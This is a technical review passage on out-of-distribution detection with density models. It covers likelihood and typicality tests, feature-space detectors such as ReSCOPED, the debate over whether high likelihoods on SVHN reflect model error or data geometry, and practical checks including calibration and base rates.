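All the tests above start with a model of pixels. In *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) asked whether likelihood works better on the features a classifier computes just before choosing a label. They also proved that the one-sided rule is the best possible detector under one assumption about the OOD data.

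The proof starts from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about choosing between two known distributions. Let p_in and p_out be the densities of in-distribution and OOD inputs. For any false-alarm rate, the highest detection rate comes from flagging inputs with a large ratio

r(x) = p_out(x) / p_in(x)

If OOD inputs are spread uniformly over the region, p_out(x) is a constant c, and the ratio r(x) is c/p_in(x). Ranking inputs by increasing p_in(x) is then the same as ranking them by decreasing r(x), so no detector can have a higher AUROC than one that uses p_in(x).

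This result favours the one-sided rule over the typicality test. Suppose the in-distribution data are the 100-dimensional Gaussian and OOD inputs are spread uniformly over a cube extending from −10 to 10 in every coordinate. Almost all the OOD inputs lie far outside the shell and practically none fall near the origin, so flagging high-density inputs as well would not help. But uniform OOD data are an unrealistic assumption for photographs. Uniformly random pixels look like coloured static, which likelihoods already detect, whereas images of house numbers occupy a tiny part of pixel space. Whether OOD data are uniform also depends on the coordinates, and Järve and colleagues only conjecture that suitable coordinates always exist.

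The experiments use a diffusion model trained on features from ResNet-18, a standard image classifier. One score for each image is its log-likelihood, and another is the latent term. A third score computes the diffusion model's error in predicting added noise for each of the classifier's five most likely labels, then measures how clearly one label fits better than the rest.

They used OpenOOD, a benchmark that separates OOD images into near ones, which resemble the training data, and far ones. Each cell gives the AUROC for near, then far:

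| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 0.87 / 0.92 | 0.76 / 0.79 | 0.52 / 0.64 |
| Latent term | 0.89 / 0.93 | 0.76 / 0.78 | 0.59 / 0.71 |
| Noise-prediction error | 0.88 / 0.90 | 0.80 / 0.77 | 0.81 / 0.86 |
| Simple Gaussian | 0.69 / 0.75 | 0.70 / 0.67 | 0.71 / 0.77 |
| Best of six existing detectors | 0.91 / 0.93 | 0.81 / 0.83 | 0.84 / 0.94 |

Changing the space fixes the one-sided rule on CIFAR-10. Its AUROC was 0.93 on SVHN, whose images usually get higher pixel likelihoods than CIFAR-10's, and 0.86 on CIFAR-100, where pixel-based typicality scores about 0.55. On ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, the log-likelihood did little better than chance on near-OOD images and did worse than a Gaussian that ignores correlations between features. Järve and colleagues suspect that their diffusion model was too small for 200 classes. It took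 nearly 19 hours to train on one GPU, while the Gaussian took less than a minute on a laptop CPU.

### Typicality in pretrained features

A classifier's features require labelled training images. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, instead used large pretrained networks without changing them: DINOv3 for images, and BERT and Qwen3 for text. They trained a small diffusion model on the features z of in-distribution inputs and computed

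T(z) = ‖s(z)‖² / κ(z)

where s(z) is the gradient of log p(z) with respect to z, and κ(z) is minus the sum of the second derivatives of log p(z), one for each coordinate. The two quantities have the same average over draws from p. For a standard Gaussian, s(z) = −z and κ(z) = d, so T(z) = ‖z‖²/d. This is 1 on the shell and 0 at the centre, which makes the statistic a version of the annulus test that does not need Gaussian features.

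The typical value of T may differ from 1 for real features, so the detector, ReSCOPED, fits a KDE to the values of T on in-distribution data and flags inputs whose values are rare. Barkley and colleagues compared it with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a feature vector lies from the average after allowing for the features' covariances. Flagging large distances is the same as applying the one-sided likelihood rule to a fitted Gaussian.

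| Data | Pretrained network | ReSCOPED | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | DINOv3, large | 0.969 | 0.983 |
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100 | DINOv3, small | 0.864 | 0.864 |
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100 | DINOv3, large | 0.969 | 0.970 |
| ImageNet-200 → similar images | DINOv3, small | 0.614 | 0.707 |
| ImageNet-200 → similar images | DINOv3, large | 0.882 | 0.887 |
| Assistant requests → unsupported requests | BERT | 0.815 | 0.791 |
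| Assistant requests → unsupported requests | Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 0.900 | 0.903 |
| Film reviews → other text | BERT | 0.802 | 0.965 |
| Film reviews → other text | Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 0.949 | 0.951 |

On CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100, both detectors reach 0.97 with the large DINOv3. The comparison with pixel models is uneven because DINOv3 was trained on far more images than the 50,000 in CIFAR-10's training set. Still, a user with access to such a network gets this benefit without needing labels or training the network further.

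With the strongest networks, the choice of detector hardly matters, and the simpler one is usually slightly ahead. These results are therefore stronger evidence for the value of good features than for typicality. ReSCOPED trains in about two minutes and adds 5.4 milliseconds per request to the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, so a system could reject an unsuitable request before the model starts writing an answer. But it needs a noise level, which Barkley and colleagues chose by comparing SVHN with CelebA and then kept for every test, while the Mahalanobis distance needs only a mean and a covariance matrix.

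Features also discard information. Choi and colleagues give the extreme case of a classifier that uses only the first pixel of an image to solve its task. A detector that used that classifier's features would accept any image with an ordinary first pixel. Real features keep far more information, but training often makes them insensitive to blur or compression, so they are better suited to detecting unfamiliar objects than faulty sensors. A hospital concerned about both could run one test on features and another in noise space, then combine their p-values.

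## What the tests miss, and whether the model is to blame

Testing in a different space changes which OOD inputs a detector misses, but every space leaves some undetected. Some misses result from how the test is calculated and would occur even with a perfect model. Others may come from errors in the model, and researchers disagree about whether such errors explain the high likelihoods of SVHN images.

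### Batches with an ordinary average

As a batch grows, its average −log p settles at the expected value for the distribution q that produced it. The test statistic therefore tends to

|E_q[−log p(x)] − H(p)|

where E_q is the average over inputs from q. If this quantity is zero, larger batches do not help. (In practice, the average over the training data takes the place of H(p), and the blind spot moves with it.)

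The decomposition used for the entropy estimate gives E_q[−log p(x)] = H(q) + KL(q ‖ p). This sum equals H(p) only if the entropy of q is lower than the model's by exactly KL(q ‖ p). The batch test can therefore miss only distributions that are less varied than the model.

A typicality test can miss a distribution that differs from the model if both give the same average −log p. Suppose the model is a 100-dimensional standard Gaussian, and q is a zero-mean Gaussian with variance 1.5 in 50 coordinates and 0.5 in the other 50. The average of ‖x‖² under q is 75 + 25 = 100, the same as under the model, so the average −log p under q equals the model's entropy, 141.9 nats. That average is the sum of q's own entropy, 134.7 nats, and its KL divergence from the model, 7.2 nats. The standard deviation of −log p is 7.9 nats under q and 7.1 under the model. A typicality test with a 1 percent false-alarm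 rate therefore flags only about 2 percent of batches from q, whether they contain ten inputs or 10,000.

The two Gaussians are easy to tell apart using the sum of the squares of the first 50 coordinates minus the sum of the squares of the rest. This statistic averages 0 for draws from the model and 50 for draws from q, a difference of 3.5 standard deviations, so someone who knew to use it could usually recognise a single input from q. A test for a change in spread that used only the log-likelihoods would need a batch of roughly 600 inputs to detect q 90% of the time.

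Nalisnick and colleagues state that the test will detect inputs from q in large enough batches unless the typical set of q lies inside the model's typical set. They prove this by contradiction. If the statistic tends to zero for some q, then large batches from q have an average −log p within ε of H(p), so by definition they belong to the model's typical set. They conclude that the typical set of q must lie inside the model's.

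That last step holds for sequences that carry nearly all of q's probability, but not for every sequence in its typical set. In the Gaussian example, take vectors whose 50 narrow coordinates are all zero and whose 50 wide ones have an average square of 3. Their −log q equals H(q) exactly, so they belong to the typical set of q. But their −log p is 25 nats above the model's entropy, so they lie outside the model's typical set. Taken literally, the subset condition therefore implies that a large enough batch will expose this q. In fact no batch size will, so the condition on averages is safer to use.

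### Inputs that share a log-likelihood

Some distributions produce log-likelihoods with the same mean, spread and shape as those of the model's own samples. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, give two examples based on a standard Gaussian in the plane. One flips the sign of a draw's second coordinate when the two coordinates have different signs, so that every point lands in the upper right or lower left quadrant. The other moves each draw onto a diagonal line. Both changes preserve the draw's distance from the origin, and log p depends only on that distance, so all three distributions have identical distributions of log-likelihoods. Even a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the log-likelihoods would fail to distinguish them at any batch size.

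Zhang and colleagues prove that every statistic computed from a single input has such blind spots, even if it uses perfect knowledge of the in-distribution data. As in the argument for using several statistics, one can make some inputs more common and others rarer among those that share a value, without changing how often that value occurs. Any threshold then flags the same share of the original and altered distributions, so the detection rate equals the false-alarm rate and the AUROC is 0.5. The result also covers detectors that use a classifier, since they too reduce thousands of pixel values to one number.

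Zhang and colleagues add that no statistic can be better than another against every kind of OOD data. If two different tests have the same false-alarm rate, say 1 percent of in-distribution inputs, each flags some inputs that the other does not. When all the OOD data fall among the inputs that only the first test flags, the first test detects all of them and the second detects none. The result is reversed when the OOD data fall among the inputs that only the second test flags.

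The theorem doesn't establish how often such distributions occur in practice. A real fault is unlikely to move every image onto a diagonal line, but real data sometimes come close to such a distribution. Upside-down CIFAR-10 images were one case, and Song, Song and Ermon (2019), in *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization*, found a similar one with entirely different images. They trained RealNVP, a flow older than Glow, on FashionMNIST and tested it on KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters. The two sets of likelihoods nearly coincided, and the AUROC was 0.47 with the one-sided rule and 0.45 with a two-sided test.

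Other inputs from the same source can provide information that a single input's log-likelihood lacks. Batch normalization rescales the values inside a network using their mean and variance, which after training normally come from the training data. Song and colleagues instead computed the mean and variance from a batch containing the inputs under test. They then measured how much each input's likelihood changed as the share of test inputs in the batch rose from 10 to 90 percent. This gave an AUROC of 1.00 on KMNIST. The result does not contradict the theorem, because each score depends on a whole batch.

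The typicality score can do better than chance even when the log-likelihood does not, because it takes an absolute value, which puts very low and very high likelihoods on the same side. On CIFAR-10 → SVHN, for example, typicality does well with Glow although the one-sided rule ranks the images backwards. Zhang and colleagues write that the score is no better than chance whenever the log-likelihood is no better than chance, because subtracting a constant only shifts and rescales the values. This is correct when the two distributions of log-likelihoods coincide, but not in general, because the argument leaves out the absolute value.

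### Two explanations for the high likelihoods

Zhang and colleagues reject what they call the typical set hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, the true distribution behind CIFAR-10 could be very dense around images like SVHN's, but in a region so small that samples practically never land there, just as they rarely land near the centre of a high-dimensional Gaussian. Zhang and colleagues think the true density of house numbers is zero and the models wrongly assign them a high density.

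Nalisnick and colleagues are less committed to the hypothesis than this debate makes them seem. They wrote about the typical set of the model, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that later papers applied the idea to the data. A model can have dense regions outside its typical set because it misestimates their density, so their 2019 conjecture is compatible with both explanations.

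Zhang and colleagues' main objection is about the support of a distribution, which is the set of inputs it can produce. If the true CIFAR-10 density is high at an image of a house number, then the distribution that produced CIFAR-10's frogs and trucks can also produce house numbers, however rarely. Zhang and colleagues would not expect it to do so even with infinitely many samples, though they concede that nobody can test this assumption.

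Zhang and colleagues also derive two consequences of overlapping supports that they consider implausible. One is that no test could then separate the two data sets perfectly. This is a weak argument against overlap, because the unavoidable error can be negligible, as it is for points near the centre of the Gaussian shell. The claim is also false in their example of the diagonal line. The points on the line all lie in the support of the Gaussian, yet a test that flags points with two equal coordinates would detect every one of them and almost surely never raise a false alarm.

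The other consequence is that a wrong model can detect OOD data better than the true one. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this by treating a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 as the true distribution. They drew 40,000 images from it, trained a second Glow on them for 50 passes, and used both models to detect CelebA with the one-sided rule. The second model fitted new samples from the first worse than the first did (3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45), but it detected CelebA better, with an AUROC of 0.98 against 0.96. Its errors had lowered the likelihood of the CelebA images more than that of the samples. The model that best describes the training data need not be the best detector, because detection also depends on the OOD data, which play no part in training.

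### The coin-toss argument

Zhang and colleagues also ask why anyone should prefer the typical set to other sets. They use the example of a coin that lands heads 75 percent of the time. For 100 tosses, the typical set consists of the sequences with about 75 heads and leaves out the sequence of 100 heads.

Replacing one typical sequence, such as 75 heads followed by 25 tails, with 100 heads gives a set of the same size with a slightly higher total probability, because 100 heads is 3²⁵, or about 850 billion, times as probable as the sequence it replaces. If the reason to use the typical set is that it is small and probable, the new set is a better choice. Yet a test based on the new set would accept 100 heads and reject a sequence with exactly the expected number of tails.

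The argument does show that size and probability cannot justify choosing the typical set. Nalisnick and colleagues themselves note that it is not the smallest set with high probability, although its size is of the same order. The smallest such set consists of the most probable sequences, which are the ones the one-sided rule accepts.

But the choice stops being arbitrary once the user says what might have gone wrong. If someone may have swapped the coin for one with a different bias, 100 heads is strong evidence, because a two-headed coin produces it every time and the original coin does so about three times in ten trillion. No other bias makes a sequence with 75 heads more probable than the original, so the typicality test accepts the right sequences. If instead a machine may have sorted the results before reporting them, 75 heads followed by 25 tails is the suspicious sequence, and the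 typicality test will accept it. As in the impossibility proof, neither set is better until someone specifies the alternatives.

### How a good generator can misjudge OOD inputs

Models trained on CIFAR-10 do not generate house numbers, which seems to be evidence against the idea that they wrongly assign house numbers high probability. Zhang and colleagues respond with a small calculation in which the true distribution is uniform over 10⁶ inputs, each with probability 10⁻⁶. Another 10⁴ inputs are OOD and have a true probability of zero. A slightly wrong model assigns 1 percent of the total probability to the OOD inputs, divided evenly among them.

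Each OOD input then has a probability of 10⁻⁶, and each in-distribution input has 0.99 × 10⁻⁶. The one-sided rule ranks every pair wrongly, so its AUROC is 0. The model still produces in-distribution inputs 99 percent of the time, and its average −log p on new in-distribution data rises only from 13.8155 to 13.8255 nats. With 100 OOD inputs instead of 10⁴, moving 0.01 percent of the probability has the same effect on the ranking and adds only 0.0001 nats to the average.

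The real gap is far larger than the 1 percent in this example. Glow assigns a typical SVHN image about 2³³⁰⁰ times the density it assigns a typical CIFAR-10 image. In 3,072 dimensions, however, even a gap that large need not mean that the model has put much probability in the wrong place. If each colour value in a smooth image had half as many plausible settings as in a textured one, smooth images would fill about 1/2³⁰⁷² of the volume that textured images fill. A tiny share of the total probability would then be enough to give each smooth image an extremely high density.

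Zhang and colleagues give a reason to think the volumes differ in this way. There are many more ways to arrange pixels into a textured pattern than into a smooth one. In a solid-colour image, the extreme case, the first pixel determines all the others. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that others had used the same reasoning about small volumes to explain why a true distribution might never produce its densest images. The arithmetic supports both explanations equally well, and the disagreement is about whether the true distribution also puts a little probability on house numbers.

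### What experiments can settle

Wang and colleagues offer the best evidence that the failure isn't unique to deep models. A multivariate Gaussian they fitted to CIFAR-10 failed on SVHN just as Glow does. Gaussians fitted to CelebA and TinyImageNet also failed, with one-sided AUROCs on SVHN of 0.03 and 0.00 respectively. The two-sided test raised these figures to 0.80 and 0.81. They suggest that the geometry of high-dimensional probability may explain the failures better than defects of deep models do.

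A Gaussian has no convolutional layers, so their result does show that these layers, which Zhang and colleagues suspect of making the problem worse, are not necessary for it. But a Gaussian is also a very poor model of photographs, and samples from it look nothing like frogs or trucks. We would therefore expect it to fail if model error were the cause.

Wang and colleagues also trained a VAE on CIFAR-10 and treated it as the true distribution, so that they could check other models against it. They made outliers by setting half of the VAE's hidden variables to zero, and the VAE gave these outliers a higher density than its ordinary samples. They then used 80,000 samples from the VAE to train PixelCNN++ and an energy-based model, which learns an unnormalised score for each image instead of a probability. Both models correctly gave the outliers higher likelihoods, but the energy-based model's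 likelihoods for outliers and ordinary samples overlapped much more than the VAE's did.

Other researchers had found that energy-based models sometimes give SVHN-like images low likelihoods, which looks like a sign of a better model, but in this experiment a similar tendency was an error. The experiment proves that a distribution over images can have outliers with high density and that a model can learn them correctly. It does not show that the distribution of real photographs has any, because the true distribution in the experiment was itself a VAE.

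Evidence on the other side comes from models trained to avoid the problem. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* trained a flow to directly lower the density of chosen OOD images. Zhang and colleagues did the same with PixelCNN++ without lowering the likelihood of in-distribution data. This shows that a network can fit CIFAR-10 equally well without assigning higher likelihood to house numbers, but ordinary training does not produce such a network.

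Showing that a model can avoid the high likelihoods does not prove that they are wrong. If house numbers have almost no total probability under the true distribution, lowering their density would barely reduce the model's expected log-likelihood, even if the original density had been right. Testing on held-out CIFAR-10 images cannot show whether it was right, because none of those images come from the region where the density was lowered.

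Differences between models are a little more informative. For models trained on CelebA and tested on CIFAR-10, Nalisnick and colleagues found that the likelihoods of the two datasets overlapped much less with PixelCNN and a VAE than with Glow. These models cannot all be right about the density of CIFAR-10 images relative to faces, so at least some OOD likelihoods reflect the choice of model. The models' agreement on SVHN is harder to interpret, because they may all be right or, as Zhang and colleagues believe, share a bias. Overall, the evidence makes substantial model error very likely, but it does not rule out that the true distribution has high density where some OOD images lie.

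### Why a two-sided test can correct for model error

The two-sided test can work even if the typical set hypothesis is false because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, it can compensate for the model's errors. Suppose that new in-distribution images have the same spread of log-likelihoods as the training images. If the model wrongly gives some OOD images much higher likelihoods, those images will be farther from the training average than most in-distribution images, and the test will flag them. The same reasoning applies to density-of-states estimation.

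An example from Song and colleagues shows this in one dimension, where a Gaussian has no shell. Half of the data lie near −1 and half near 1, each half with a standard deviation of 0.1. The best-fitting single Gaussian has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1, so its density is highest at 0. That point is ten standard deviations from the mean of either group, and the true density there is below 10⁻²⁰.

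Under the one-sided rule, 0 is the most normal input possible, but the two-sided test rejects it. The average −log p of the data is 1.42 nats. The standard deviation is only 0.10, because nearly all the data lie about the same distance from the model's centre. At 0, −log p is 0.92 nats, which is five standard deviations below the average.

The test catches the model's error at 0 only because its threshold comes from held-out real data. Samples from the fitted Gaussian have the same average −log p as the real data, but the standard deviation of those values is 0.71 nats, so a threshold taken from the samples would let 0 pass as an ordinary draw.

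The repair has a drawback when the model's likelihoods are wrong in the other direction or not wrong at all. Song and colleagues measured this on two models trained on CIFAR-10. Their two-sided test ranks each image's likelihood among those of the training data and measures how far that rank is from the middle. LSUN contains photographs of rooms and outdoor scenes.

| Model | OOD data | One-sided AUROC | Two-sided AUROC |
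|---|---|---|---|
| RealNVP | SVHN | 0.07 | 0.86 |
| RealNVP | ImageNet | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| RealNVP | LSUN | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| PixelCNN++ | SVHN | 0.10 | 0.86 |
| PixelCNN++ | ImageNet | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| PixelCNN++ | LSUN | 0.72 | 0.60 |

The test corrects the failure on SVHN, does worse on LSUN and makes no difference on ImageNet. The formula for testing both sides predicts the losses on LSUN (0.58 and 0.60). The calibration steps and the results are the same whether the user thinks of the upper threshold as a boundary of the typical set or as a patch for a faulty model. The explanation matters more to people who build models, because if the model is at fault, a better training method could eventually make the upper threshold unnecessary. Eight years of progress in generating images have not done so, but Zhang and colleagues' calculation shows why better images alone might not be enough.

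### Changing the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that density-based tests have a problem even with a perfect model, because a density depends on the coordinates that describe the data. An invertible change of coordinates lowers the density where it stretches space and raises it where it squeezes space, as with a flow's Jacobian term. It changes neither the underlying object nor the chance of observing it. Le Lan and Dinh propose that, given unlimited data and a perfect model, an anomaly detector should give the same answer in any coordinates, just as the right label for a photograph does not depend on its file format. Neither the one-sided rule nor the typicality test meets this standard.

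Ordinary image processing can change log-likelihoods substantially. For example, software converts a stored photograph to physical light intensity roughly by squaring each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1. This divides the density at each value x by 2x. For a 32 × 32 colour image, a dark picture with all its values near 0.1 gains about 4,900 nats of log-likelihood, and a bright one with values near 0.9 loses about 1,800. The difference between the two pictures' log-likelihoods therefore shifts by about 9,700 bits, nearly three times the gap between SVHN and CIFAR-10.

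There are also coordinates in which the tests can reject nothing. If we replace each coordinate of a 100-dimensional standard Gaussian with the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below it, the result is uniform over a cube, with a density of 1 everywhere. Then −log p is 0 for every input and the entropy is also 0, so every point has a typicality score of 0. The origin, whose −log p was 50 nats from the entropy in the old coordinates, is now the centre of the cube and perfectly typical. Le Lan and Dinh note that a similar change of coordinates exists for any distribution with a positive density on a convex region.

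They also show that changing a single coordinate can give the points almost any chosen densities. Suppose a region A contains 5 percent of the probability and only normal inputs, and the coordinates are chosen so that the density is 0.1 inside A and 1 outside. The entropy is then about 0.12 nats, and −log p is 2.3 inside A and 0 outside, so both tests flag the normal inputs in A first.

Fixing the final distribution doesn't prevent this, which is a problem for tests in a flow's noise space. For any two points in a standard Gaussian of two or more dimensions, Le Lan and Dinh construct an invertible function that swaps their densities and leaves the distribution unchanged. They first map the Gaussian to a uniform cube, then rotate the space inside a small region containing both points. The rotation is half a turn at the points' distance from the region's centre and fades to zero at its edge.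 This swaps the points without changing any volume, and the inverse map then restores the Gaussian. Two perfect flows can therefore turn the same images into exactly Gaussian noise but place different images near the origin.

These functions are contrived, and Le Lan and Dinh say that people rarely design inputs to mislead a detector. They also give an example in plain pixel values, where nearly all the pixels in a sample are close to black, about one in 1,000 is white, and one in 10,000 is a particular dark grey. The black pixels are spread over a volume 1,000 times as large as the white ones, so both colours have a density of about 0.001, while the grey has 0.0001. The tests flag only the grey pixels, although a person would pick out the white ones. The example is less damaging to the tests than it looks, because the grey pixels are a tenth as common as the white ones. But it shows that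 people also judge anomalies by visual similarity, which pixel density doesn't measure.

Zhang and colleagues reply that an invertible change of coordinates cannot move an input into or out of the distribution's support. An input that the true distribution cannot produce has a density of zero, and its density is still zero after the change. If OOD images lie outside the support, no such change can give them a higher true density than in-distribution images.

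Le Lan and Dinh answer that adding even the slightest Gaussian noise to the images makes the density positive everywhere, so the supports of CIFAR-10 and SVHN overlap. They also observe that deep density models spread probability over the whole input space, which limits the reply to an ideal case. The flows used in practice give every image a positive density, as Zhang and colleagues' own Glow did for every CelebA face, and these likelihoods depend on the coordinates.

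Dividing one density by another avoids the problem, because the stretching factor cancels. Le Lan and Dinh therefore recommend comparing p(x) with the density of a background distribution, which requires a guess about what anomalies look like. The one-sided rule already relies on such a guess, the uniform background in Järve and colleagues' proof, and the choice of coordinates determines which distribution is uniform. Calibrating on held-out data still controls the typicality test's false-alarm rate in any coordinates, but the choice of coordinates changes which in-distribution inputs the test wrongly flags and which OOD inputs it catches.

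### Choosing which feature should be typical

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, extend the criticism to newer generative models and to typicality itself. They argue that a detector should estimate the probability that x came from another distribution. This depends on the ratio in the Neyman–Pearson lemma, whose numerator, the OOD density, cannot be determined from p(x) alone.

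In their simplest example, in-distribution data come from a Gaussian with mean 0 and OOD data from one with mean 2, both with variance 1. A model with the correct mean of 0 ranks inputs by their distance from 0, which gives the one-sided rule an AUROC of 0.86. If the model's mean is moved far to the left, the model fits the data very badly, but it ranks inputs from left to right, which is the best possible order, and the AUROC rises to 0.92.

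Li and colleagues found the same conflict in trained models. They fitted one Gaussian per class to the features of an ImageNet classifier, then gradually replaced the estimated covariances with the identity matrix. As they did so, the fit to ImageNet steadily worsened while detection of unfamiliar ImageNet classes steadily improved. Among RealNVP models of different sizes trained on CelebA and tested against CIFAR-10, the AUROC first rose and then fell as the likelihood of new faces improved. Zhang and colleagues had treated the success of a wrong model as a reason to doubt that the two distributions have overlapping supports. These results suggest that such success is a common side effect of scoring inputs by density.

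Newer architectures have the same problem. Li and colleagues tested the Diffusion Transformer, an image generator trained on ImageNet, by scoring each image with its denoising loss, which approximates a bound on −log p. The score did fairly well on iNaturalist, a set of photographs of plants and animals, but failed badly on close-up pictures of textures. The model could often reconstruct noisy textures accurately without having trained on them. The experiment used the loss itself, not its distance from the average, so it is stronger evidence against the one-sided rule than against typicality.

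Li and colleagues object that typicality depends on which feature one expects to be typical. Draws from a standard Gaussian in d dimensions lie close to the shell of radius √d, but the average of their coordinates is also nearly always close to 0. The origin has an extremely unusual length but exactly the expected average. They write that points at distance √d look highly atypical by their average, but this is true of only some of those points. One example is the vector of 100 ones, which passes the typicality test although its average of 1 is ten standard deviations too high.

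The definition of the typical set gives a reason to choose length, because log p depends on length. Li and colleagues respond that this reason depends on the density, which changes with the coordinates. They conclude that any notion of typicality involves a subjective choice of what to measure. The choice need not be bad, but it has to reflect the kinds of OOD input that matter.

They illustrate the choice with a data set containing 1,000 breeds of dog and ten breeds of cat. If half of the pictures show dogs, each dog breed has a probability of 1/2,000 and each cat breed 1/20. Under the one-sided rule, a model that has learned the breeds perfectly makes any dog look 100 times as anomalous as any cat. The typicality score removes this bias but has the same problem here as it did with the mixture of plain and busy images. The entropy is 5.3 nats, midway between the negative log-probabilities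 of a dog breed (7.6) and a cat breed (3.0), so a picture of something else could score as more typical than any dog or cat.

Li and colleagues suggest modelling a coarser description of the input that keeps only the differences that matter. If the description includes only the species, dogs and cats each have a probability of one half and a typicality score of 0, and any other animal has a probability of 0. This suits a user who wants to find other species, but a breeder looking for an unfamiliar kind of dog would need the description to include breed.

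## Checking a detector before relying on it

A test can work well with one model and fail with another, so a published AUROC is weak evidence of how a detector will perform on a new system. Engineers can learn more from five checks on their own model and data. The first needs no OOD examples, and the others mean little if it fails.

### Five checks

The first check is to compute a p-value for each of a set of in-distribution inputs that were not used in training or calibration. These p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, with about 1 percent below 0.01 and half below 0.5. Too many low values mean that the detector scores ordinary new inputs as atypical, usually because the model fits its training data too closely or because the data have changed since calibration. With 5,000 calibration inputs and 2,000 new ones, chance can put about 10 to 30 p-values below 0.01, so 25 is within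 the normal range, but 60 is cause for concern.

Wang and colleagues found a fault this way in a likelihood-ratio test that compares PixelCNN++ with a second model trained on noisy images. With the standard training settings, it rejected CIFAR-10's own test images with an AUROC above 0.9. After they changed the settings and trained for only 20 epochs, the AUROC fell to 0.52. Early stopping does not always prevent the problem. When they widened their VAEs beyond a certain size, reconstruction errors on training and held-out images diverged very early in training.

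Too few low p-values are also a problem, because the detector then catches fewer outliers than it could at the target false-alarm rate. When Bomatter and colleagues applied Tippett's method to their two strongly dependent statistics, the actual false-alarm rate fell far below the target.

The fresh inputs should differ from the old ones in the same way that inputs will when the detector is in use. In their EEG study, Bomatter and Gouk kept all the segments from each participant in the same split, so their test data came from new people. A noise-space detector with a target false-alarm rate of 1 percent wrongly flagged 1.5 percent of those segments. Splitting the segments at random would have put the same people on both sides of the split and might have hidden the difference between the target and actual rates.

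The next check is to test each pair of data sets in both directions, which exposes a score that mostly measures one property, such as simplicity. With flow-matching models, Bomatter and colleagues found that the PNG-based likelihood ratio had an AUROC of 0.884 on SVHN → CelebA but 0.077 on CelebA → SVHN, so the first test alone would have made it look reliable. The same kind of ratio had scored 1.00 on CelebA → SVHN with PixelCNN++, so the check should be repeated for each new model.

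The third check uses both near and far OOD data. *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection* (Cao, Huang and colleagues, 2020) tested detectors on chest X-rays, photographs of the retina and tissue slides. The detectors did well on some kinds of OOD image but failed to recognise those close to the training distribution.

Detectors can also miss inputs that are very different from the training data. Using a VAE trained on CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues got a two-sided AUROC of 0.42 on MNIST and 0.36 on FashionMNIST, while PixelCNN++ scored 1.00 on both. With the VAE, the likelihood ratio with a noisy second model scored 0.00 on random noise. Random and constant images are easy to generate, so every test set should include them.

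The fourth check is to train the model several times, since different random starting weights or a different optimiser can change the result. Confidence intervals often leave out this variation. Bomatter and colleagues give an interval of 0.785 to 0.796 for typicality on CIFAR-10 → SVHN, but they computed it by resampling test images under one trained model.

The AUROC of the combined test with hierarchical VAEs varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.014. If two methods both vary this much and each uses one separately trained model, the difference between their AUROCs has a standard deviation of 0.020. Averaging five runs of each method reduces this to 0.009. Comparing methods on the same models also helps, as Kim and Yoon do by scoring two versions of typicality and their other baselines with one flow.

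### How many flags are right

The last check is the detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate, because the detection rate can be low even when the AUROC is good. Given these two rates, the fraction of flagged inputs that are actually OOD depends on how common OOD inputs are.

Suppose one input in 1,000 is OOD, and a detector catches 60 percent of OOD inputs with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. Among 100,000 inputs, 100 are OOD and the detector flags 60 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 in-distribution inputs. Only 60 of the 1,059 flags, about 6 percent, are correct. A reviewer who spends a minute on each flag will need almost 18 hours to find those 60, and the other 40 OOD inputs will reach the classifier.

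The same detector looks much better where OOD inputs are common:

| Share of inputs that are OOD | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 98% |
| 1 in 10 | 87% |
| 1 in 100 | 38% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.6% |

Image benchmarks are usually near the top of this table. If only one input in 1,000 is OOD, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.06 percent, without lowering the detection rate, for half of the flags to be correct. Such a threshold is difficult to set because only about three of 5,000 held-out inputs would lie beyond it.

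### What image benchmarks measure

The linear white-noise test did well on six common pairings of image data sets using only the covariances between pixels. These covariances reflect how smoothly colours change from one pixel to the next, but carry little information about which objects are present. Wang and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks do not necessarily test whether a model captures the content of images. A high score on CIFAR-10 → SVHN is therefore no evidence that a deep model captures content, though it might.

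They built replacements with different content but similar texture and background. The first is a subset of CIFAR-100 that leaves out vehicles and all animals except insects. Because CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 share an origin, their images differ less in how they were prepared.

For the others, they used BigGAN, an image generator that takes a class label and random noise. Giving two classes half the weight each produces hybrid images, which served as in-distribution data. The OOD images show one class or the other. Wang and colleagues chose three pairs of classes by hand so that the backgrounds matched, generated 200,000 images for each setup, and shrank them to 32 × 32 pixels. These are AUROCs for single images, using a VAE with 64 hidden variables:

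| OOD images | PixelCNN++, one-sided | PixelCNN++, two-sided | VAE, one-sided | VAE, two-sided | Linear white noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 subset | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Sea snake, electric ray | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Bus, vending machine | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Elephant, magpie | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.62 |

With PixelCNN++, the two-sided test scores 0.57 or 0.58 on every synthetic set, whereas autoregressive models averaged 0.76 on the six common pairings. The VAE does better on two of the synthetic sets, but on those two the one-sided rule beats the two-sided test. Much of typicality's success on standard benchmarks therefore comes from differences in texture.

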